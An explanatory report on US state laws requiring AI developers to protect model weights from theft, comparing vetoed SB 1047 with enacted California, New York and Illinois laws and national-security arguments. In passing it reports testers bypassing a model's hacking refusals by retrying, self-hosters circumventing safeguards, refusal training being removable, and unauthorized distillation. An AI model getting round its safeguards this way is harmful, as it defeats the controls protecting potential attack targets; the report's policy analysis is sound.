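# State-mandated protection of AI model weights as a contribution to national security

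## What are model weights, and why would their theft concern national security?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Under state-mandated protection of model weights, a US state, rather than Congress, legally requires the companies that train the largest models to guard their weights against theft. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 in a bill called SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Some of the bill's supporters argued that the requirement would improve national security.

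### How training produces weights

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them over many successive steps, and outputs a prediction of the next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that a high weight makes a connection between two steps count for a lot, while a weight near zero makes it count for almost nothing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model transforms inputs into outputs.

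Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. The weights start out more or less random. The developer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well, though no engineer could explain what most of the weights do. Further training then adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

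Training a model is expensive. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding much of the research behind them. Newer models have long since overtaken both. The trained weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The file also works without the developer's machines or permission. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation that uses the weights) to run the model. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

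The files are large but manageable. A model with a trillion weights, the size that the research group Epoch AI lists for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) at two bytes per weight. A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would move those 16 trillion bits in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A thief who used only a hundredth of the line's capacity, to hide the transfer in ordinary traffic, would need about 18.5 days. RAND sees the file's size as an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to detect or block. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to steal by memorizing it.

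### What a thief gains, and what a thief still lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls this "immediate, deployable capability" because the holder can run the model and train it further for new purposes without a research programme of its own.

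The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private lets customers use the model only through an interface it controls, where it can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures all depend on control over access. The institute was writing about models whose developers publish the weights, but the same reasoning applies to a stolen copy. A stolen model may still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but someone who holds the weights can often train that away. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. NIST (2026), the US standards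 agency, similarly concluded that however well the safeguards of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, resist clever prompting, people who host the model themselves can get round them.

The thief's most obvious remaining need is computing power, and how much it matters depends on what the thief wants to do. Any large state could run one copy. Twenty chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each would hold the 2 terabytes, and a few more would provide working space. UK AISI's long hacking tests run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and one such run cost about $85 at the advertised price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An intelligence service could pay for thousands of these runs. Serving millions of customers would take data centres, which are scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply, and 80,000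 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly sixteen times China's. A stolen model would therefore probably be worth more to a Chinese spy agency than to a Chinese cloud company.

Stealing a model's weights also does not give the thief the developer's staff. Weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but the rest remain in code, documents and people's heads. The thief will fall behind when the developer releases its next model, unless they steal that one too.

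### Open release, distillation and research secrets

Others can acquire a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Weight security, meaning the technical, physical and organisational measures that protect weights from theft or tampering, does little to prevent some of the ways they can do this.

Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish model weights for anyone to download. Users can then run these open-weight models privately, adapt them and study them, which UK AISI counts as real benefits. Publication is irreversible, and RAND observes that securing any particular copy is pointless once the weights are public.

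Distillation means training a model to imitate another, usually larger, model by learning from its outputs, without copying its weights. Developers often do this with their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and said that academics commonly use the technique too. The dispute is over distillation without permission. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of it. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. China's embassy had called an earlier White House accusation of the same kind "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.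 A company that distils in this way uses the model as a customer, so better server security would not stop it. It also gets only an imitation, whereas a stolen copy would perform as well as the original. The trade publication The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain why one strong Chinese model is much worse at hacking than its American rivals.

Research secrets are the know-how behind a model, such as a better training method or a more efficient architecture. Stealing one does not give the thief a model to run, but it can help them build better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A rival that had stolen the idea before its publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Using such a secret takes chips, data and skilled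 engineers, so fewer thieves can benefit from it. For those who can, though, it may be worth more than any single model. It is also harder to guard, since a researcher can reveal it in conversation.

### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

A stolen model is most valuable when it is new, because its advantage over freely downloadable models shrinks as open-weight developers catch up. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many tests of ability. On that estimate, a thief who copies a model a month after its release has about three months before a comparable one is free, and a thief who copies it before release has longer.

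The four-month estimate is uncertain. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares results on public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For hacking alone, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's broader measure, the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

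These measurements also cover only the past, and UK AISI cautions against reading them as forecasts. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Open-weight developers may take longer to match those jumps, and some may not want to. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without the weights, after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If that restraint lasts, stolen weights with their hacking abilities intact will keep their value for much longer than four months.

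The thief's lead shrinks over time, but the stolen model remains as capable as it was. A model that can break into a certain network in March can still do so in August if nobody has repaired the network. According to UK AISI, the lag matters because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally strong tools. A theft in the first week would take away most of that time, even if the stolen model were unremarkable by the end of the year.

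### Why the loss is public as well as commercial

The developer of a stolen model loses sales and some of its lead over competitors. But if the thief is a foreign state that uses the model to attack hospitals, power companies or ministries, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded its servers. RAND says this is why weight security, once a company's private business, has become a concern for governments and the public.

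How much damage a theft could do depends on what the models can do. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, and found it far behind the best American models at hacking. The test followed excited news coverage, including Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), which said the model had "all but erased" the American lead in AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. In another test the models had to turn 41 software flaws, all in a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The best American models reached the most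 serious outcome, the power to run code of the attacker's choosing, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the models were in roughly the condition in which a thief would have them. The gap between the two sets of scores is therefore a fair first estimate of what the Chinese state would have gained that month by stealing an American model instead of using a Chinese one, and at least on these tests the gain was substantial.

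The tests were easier than a real attack on a target such as a well-run ministry, because the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack path that its designers had built in. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. Still, attackers do use AI models outside the laboratory. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Axios reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

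The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in dual-use biology (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) in a recent evaluation. This result measures the model's willingness to answer, not how far the answers would take someone towards a weapon.

### SB 1047 and the division of powers

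State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to protect them against theft, including by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers, often states, that pursue a target over time by several routes. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a duty to secure model weights, which, according to Nee, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

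Security against foreign countries is mainly a federal task in the United States, because the Constitution gives defence, foreign relations and foreign commerce to Congress and the president. The states have a general power to protect the health and safety of people within their borders, and California's legislators framed SB 1047 as a use of that power. In the bill's opening findings, they warn that future AI could help create weapons of mass destruction and tools for cyberattack, and claim that the state government has an "essential role" in avoiding the most severe risks. The findings do not contain the phrase "national security" or mention any foreign country.

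## What did SB 1047 require, and what do enacted state laws require?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to protect their weights to a standard that a court could enforce. The state laws enacted since then (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) instead require large developers to publish their own security practices and follow them. None of these laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down, or to report a theft of weights until it has led to injury, death or a catastrophe.

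### Which models and companies SB 1047 covered

SB 1047 placed duties on whoever trained a "covered model". Until 2027, the term meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Developers had to make their own reasonable estimate of that cost, based on average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

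SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Below that price, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stay outside the bill, so as prices fell, the dollar threshold would have determined which models were covered. Legislators were looking ahead to models larger than GPT-4. At the $78 million training cost that RAND cites, GPT-4 would have fallen below the dollar threshold.

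A company could also have created a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data). It would have taken on a developer's duties for the new version if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both operation thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. The bill had no exception for companies with low revenue. It defined a "person" as a private individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a federal laboratory that trained its own model would have had no duties.

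The duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies combined with other software. A copy fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the definition, read literally, excluded a copy that the developer tuned for $1 million. A court would probably have treated that copy as the covered model itself, because the training behind it exceeded the main threshold, but the developer could have disputed this.

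Most of the bill's duties aim to prevent "critical harm". The term covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity are included too. A harm counts only if a covered model or a derivative causes or materially enables it.

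This definition covered only harms that arose from the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. The word "storage" could have covered harm done with a copy stolen from a badly guarded server. The legislature also defined critical infrastructure by the effect that its loss would have "in the state", so a blackout in Texas caused with a stolen model would probably have counted only under the clause on comparable harms.

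### The duty to protect weights

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe modification of it after training (section 22603(a)(1)). Administrative protections would include limits on which employees may open the files, technical ones encryption, and physical ones locks and guards. The duty covered every copy that the developer controlled.

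That clause covers theft of weights, although it contains neither "theft" nor "weights", because a thief needs unauthorized access. The bill also explicitly lists theft of weights as a reportable incident. The early deadline is sensible because training runs for months and the developer saves partly trained copies along the way, which could be stolen long before the model is finished.

SB 1047 also required the protections to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from advanced persistent threats. The more damage a model could do, the stronger its protections had to be. The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat covers physical intrusion and deception as well as hacking. It does not mention foreign states, but it describes a foreign intelligence service well, so developers would have had to plan for more than ordinary criminals.

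SB 1047 did not require a developer's defences to succeed. Its final version included the word "reasonable", which an earlier draft lacked. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a forum post, quotes that draft and calls the part about advanced persistent threats the bill's "single biggest flaw". A successful theft by a foreign state would have looked like strong evidence that the developer had broken the law as drafted. The final wording would have let the developer defend itself by showing that its defences were reasonable, even though they had failed.

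The bill did not list the measures that a reasonable developer takes. It gave courts four things to weigh when they judged whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its written safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks of critical harm.

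In a lax industry, the comparison with other developers would have favoured every company, since each could point to the others. But all four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry's practice unreasonable. The state could also have added detail to the standard over time, because from 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue yearly guidance, which could include "more specific components of" the duties in section 22603.

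The developer had to write the protocol before training and review it every year. The protocol had to set out the developer's safeguards in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. The developer had to publish a copy, redacted where public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality required, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. A separate clause barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

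### Full shutdown and rented computing power

Before it began training, a developer also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." This meant stopping the training of the covered model and the operation of that model and all its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. The definition therefore excluded stolen copies running on a thief's machines and copies of open-weight models downloaded by strangers.

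SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it left each developer to set the conditions for a shutdown in its own safety and security protocol. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that violated the bill. When shutting a model down, a developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network that relied on the model.

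Section 22604 put a related duty on companies that rent out computing power. It applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster, which the bill defined as machines that are linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, can theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second, and can be used to train AI. A cluster with that minimum capacity would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in real training.

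When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to record the internet addresses the customer connected from, keep records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee called these "know your customer" requirements, a term borrowed from banking. They would have caught few thieves, because running a stolen model takes a few dozen chips, far fewer than training one, and renting that many would not have triggered the duty.

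### Incident reports and audits

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The definition includes "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights, provided the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The harm itself did not have to occur. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that was good at hacking, the developer would have had to report it even if the copy went unused.

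The report would have gone to California's Attorney General, whom the bill did not require to pass it on. No clause mentions the FBI or any other federal recipient. This is a surprising gap in a bill whose supporters stressed national security, although nothing in the text would have stopped the Attorney General from sharing the report with federal agencies.

SB 1047 also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026, two years earlier than an Assembly committee had proposed. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and checked compliance with all of section 22603, including the protections for weights and the shutdown capability. The auditor's report would have had to identify any failures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted version, and the Attorney General could have asked for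 the full one. A developer whose model was in commercial or public use would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

### Penalties, and whether stolen weights are stolen property

The Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke any of these duties. Under section 22606, the largest penalty would have applied only to violations that caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That penalty would have covered violations from 1 January 2026 onwards.

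The bill capped the penalty at 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. Researchers' salaries and the cost of data did not count. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the bottom of the range the bill covered, the caps come to $10 million and $30 million. The bill set much smaller penalties for operators of computing clusters: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations.

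The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs, none of which depended on a listed consequence. A judge could therefore have ordered a developer to repair weak security before anyone exploited it.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights because the developer's protections were unreasonably weak, and nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone. Whether the developer's violation caused "theft or misappropriation of property" depends on how one reads the bill, because it did not define property and no court ever interpreted the phrase.

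Stealing model weights probably counts as theft or misappropriation under the bill's main penalty provision. The bill's list of incidents applies the same two words to model weights. "Misappropriation" is also the usual legal term for taking a trade secret, and it fits a theft that leaves the original in place. The bill refers elsewhere to trade secrets and directs courts to interpret it liberally. It would also be strange for the bill to create a security duty but withhold its main penalty for the worst security failure.

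There is a reasonable argument that the phrase does not cover stolen weights. The list of consequences begins with harm to "another human", which suggests that legislators had harm to outsiders in mind, whereas the weights are the developer's own property. On this view, the phrase covers a model that steals money from a bank, but not the theft of a developer's weights, because the developer is the victim. SB 53, which the same legislature passed a year later, defines property as "tangible or intangible property". The drafters may have added this definition because they noticed an uncertainty in the earlier bill, or only to tidy the wording.

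If the stolen model was dangerous enough, the Attorney General could still have sought the same penalty by arguing that the violation posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

### Where SB 1047 gave way to federal authority

Legislators tried to avoid conflict between the bill and federal policy. Section 22603(i) required developers to "consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from" the US AI Safety Institute (then part of NIST, now operating as CAISI), NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The bill placed a stricter duty on the state's Government Operations Agency, whose audit rules and safety guidance had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the institute and NIST.

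Section 22603(j) of SB 1047 exempted products and services from the bill's duties to the extent that those duties "would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract with a federal government entity". The exemption was narrow. If a contract merely set a lower level of security than the bill, a developer could have complied with both by meeting the higher one. The duties also still applied to every use outside the contract, even if a federal agency had already trained or used the model.

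Finally, under section 22609 the chapter "does not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This clause did not narrow the chapter's reach, because federal law would displace a conflicting state statute without it.

### What three states enacted instead

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating a rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite repealed the December text and replaced it with wording close to California's. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template". Their provisions on weight security match almost word for word.

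All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. They drop SB 1047's $100 million condition and instead reserve the main duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up that trained a powerful model before it had much revenue would have been subject to every duty in SB 1047, but none of the newer laws requires it to publish a security framework.

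| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight security** | Reasonable protections, including against advanced persistent threats | Publish and follow own practices | Publish in detail and follow own practices | Publish and follow own practices |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Report of weight theft** | To the Attorney General within 72 hours, if it raises the risk of critical harm | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if death or injury results | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, if death or injury results | To the state emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, if death or injury results |
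| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Start of weight-security duty** | Never in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

### Whether the enacted laws set a minimum standard

The central duty in SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The Act, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten matters on which the framework must describe the developer's approach. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the law, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*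 (2025), treats this item as a disclosure requirement.

SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework requires two employees to approve every transfer of weights, and one employee transfers them alone, the company has broken state law. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nothing was stolen. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, whose largest penalty applied only if the violation had a consequence listed in the bill. It is also easier to prove that a company broke its own written rule than that it failed to act reasonably.

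SB 53 does not, however, dictate what security a developer must promise. A developer could keep its weights on isolated machines behind armed guards or in an ordinary cloud account, and it would comply either way if it described its practice truthfully and followed it. The Act has no counterpart to the word "reasonable" in SB 1047 and does not mention advanced persistent threats. A developer may also lower its standard if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The lack of a required level of security is the main criticism of SB 53 as a weight-security law, and it applies equally to the New York and Illinois versions.

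A defender of SB 53 can argue that its text puts some pressure on developers to protect model weights. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's storage of a model. A developer that published only the statement "we take security seriously" might therefore not have a framework under the law. The developer must also describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, so a company that ignored a recognised standard for protecting weights would have to say so publicly. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

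These provisions probably require a developer to have some security practices, but they do not determine how good those practices must be. The penalties may even encourage developers to promise only modest measures, since a company can be penalized for missing an ambitious measure only if it committed to that measure in writing.

Publication does only a limited amount to expose weak practices, because a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, but the company is likely to remove the details that a critic would need. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked for the full protocol. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years but gives the Attorney General no express right to see it on request.

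The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. The better reading is that it refers to weights the developer has not published, which would include those of nearly every closed model. It could instead refer to the weights of models that no customer can use yet, in which case a developer would not have to describe how it protects the weights of a model it already sells access to. But the Act uses the verb "deploy" for making a model available to others, and legislators would presumably have used it here if they had meant models not yet on the market.

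New York's requirement is slightly more demanding than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording requires fuller disclosure but doesn't set a level of protection. The duty begins when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

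### The Illinois duty and its start date

Section 10(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's requirement for a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights. A developer must adopt whatever safeguards it describes, but the Act does not specify which. Commentators have described the Act as requiring developers to adopt safeguards for their weights, which is a stronger description than the text supports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, is closer to the Act's wording and lists weight security among the matters that the framework must address.

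The Illinois Act's duty to write and follow a framework also starts later than some accounts suggest. Section 10(a), which contains the duty, opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". Nee gives 1 January 2027, which is when the Act as a whole takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the law begins then and that only the audit requirement begins in 2028. During 2027 a large developer in Illinois must file a disclosure statement with the state, pay a fee and report serious incidents, but it does not yet need a framework that covers its weights.

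Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

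The Illinois audit requirement should make it harder for a company to publish a good policy and then neglect it. But the auditor checks the developer against its own framework, so a company with weak written practices could pass by following them. SB 1047 would have required the auditor to assess whether the protections were reasonable. Illinois law also gives the state's emergency agency and Attorney General access to the audit report only "with redactions", so they see less than California officials would have under SB 1047.

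### When a theft must be reported

The enacted laws differ most from SB 1047 in how they treat a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights or their exfiltration (copying them out) is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York and Illinois laws have the same condition. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. This could include more than $1 billion of damage from an attack with a stolen model, but the report would come only after the thief had used the weights.

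If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and stored it without using it, SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. None of the three enacted laws requires a report in this case. The 24-hour deadline for imminent risks of death or serious injury does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. A report is most useful before the copy is used, while there is still time to warn likely targets and repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

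New York nearly required such reports. An early 2025 text of the RAISE Act on the State Senate's website treated theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one was killed or injured. The final amendment adopted California's narrower definition.

SB 53's whistleblower rules use a broader definition, which covers a theft of weights that causes death, injury or "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they report dangers to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. An employee responsible for addressing the risk of such thefts may therefore have legal protection for reporting weak security in some cases where the employer may lawfully say nothing.

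The newer laws make it easier to involve the federal government after a state receives an incident report. The AGORA text of SB 53 allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to federal authorities, and directs them to "strongly consider" any risk to national security when doing so. Illinois has a similar clause, and New York's office may share reports with other governmental bodies.

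The three laws also let developers meet state reporting requirements by complying with federal ones. In California and New York, this applies if the state designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York still requires the developer to send it a copy of each report.

Illinois goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must look for federal requirements equivalent to its own on incident reporting, catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits. A developer that meets those federal requirements counts as complying "with this Act", which on a natural reading includes the framework and its item on weights. The conditions for designating a federal regime do not mention weight security, so one could qualify and replace the Illinois framework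 without any specific provision on protecting weights.

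## Why did supporters say the bill would serve national security, and what did opponents answer?

OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that national security is a federal responsibility. It said so in a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. Wiener replied the same day that the bill would strengthen national security. Neither OpenAI's letter nor Wiener's own reply mentioned the theft of model weights, although one of the endorsements he attached appears to have. Supporters had most of what they needed to argue that protecting weights would serve national security, but they did not state all of it, so anyone who wants to test the argument must first fill in the missing parts.

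### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) first addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety and security protocols against the risk that a model helps someone make such a weapon, and California's Attorney General would have enforced the requirement. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that these risks are "best managed by the federal government", including the National Security Council, the Commerce Department with its AI Safety Institute, and the intelligence agencies.

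Kwon's most specific argument was that experts on these risks are scarce, so if California hired some of them, federal agencies would have fewer. He expected this to leave the country with weaker and more fragmented protection. The argument is reasonable, but he gave no estimate of how many experts the state would need. California's own demand might have been small, because SB 1047 left most of the technical work to developers and private auditors and required the state agency to stay consistent with federal guidance. However, the auditors would have had to find experts too.

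Much of the letter is about economic leadership. Kwon warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and he compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. He was willing to let states regulate some subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, which roughly matches what they were already doing. That September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, observed that other state bills dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop them.

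Kwon listed an executive order, voluntary commitments and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, but no federal law that already did what SB 1047 would do. He said one bill would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to resources for AI research, and the third would pay for AI education. He did not describe any of the three as placing a duty on developers.

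In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a blogger who supported the bill asked whether OpenAI would back the same text as a federal law. This is a good test, because a company that objects only to state regulation should say yes. The blogger also noted that OpenAI was supporting another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content and reached just as far beyond the state's borders. Kwon had listed deepfakes among the subjects fit for states, which helps defend his argument about national security but not his objection to a patchwork of state laws, since fifty different labelling laws would also be a patchwork.

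Kwon did not discuss theft or the shutdown capability. His objections apply to the security duty only indirectly, because the protocols he wanted left to the federal government would have included a developer's security measures, and the Attorney General would have enforced both the protocols and the security duty.

### Wiener's replies

In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener said that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that OpenAI therefore appeared to accept safety tests and the shutdown capability as reasonable. He overstated his case, because Kwon had singled out the protocols and the state's powers to enforce them, and OpenAI's silence about shutdown did not amount to agreement. But Wiener was right that Kwon never explained how any particular duty would do harm.

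Wiener wrote that requiring companies to test their models for catastrophic abilities "can only strengthen our national security". He largely conceded OpenAI's point that Congress should ideally handle the matter, but said it had not done so and doubted that it would. He added that if California had waited for Congress to act on data privacy, its residents would have no protection for their data.

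Wiener had made the same case at greater length ten days earlier, in a letter of 11 August to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, who had written to him on 7 August to oppose the bill. He described the dangers as threats to national security as well as public safety, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who objected to letting technology companies decide the country's security without constraint. He also complained that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the age of the floppy disk. He mentioned the shutdown duty only to correct Lofgren's account of it, and he did not mention theft.

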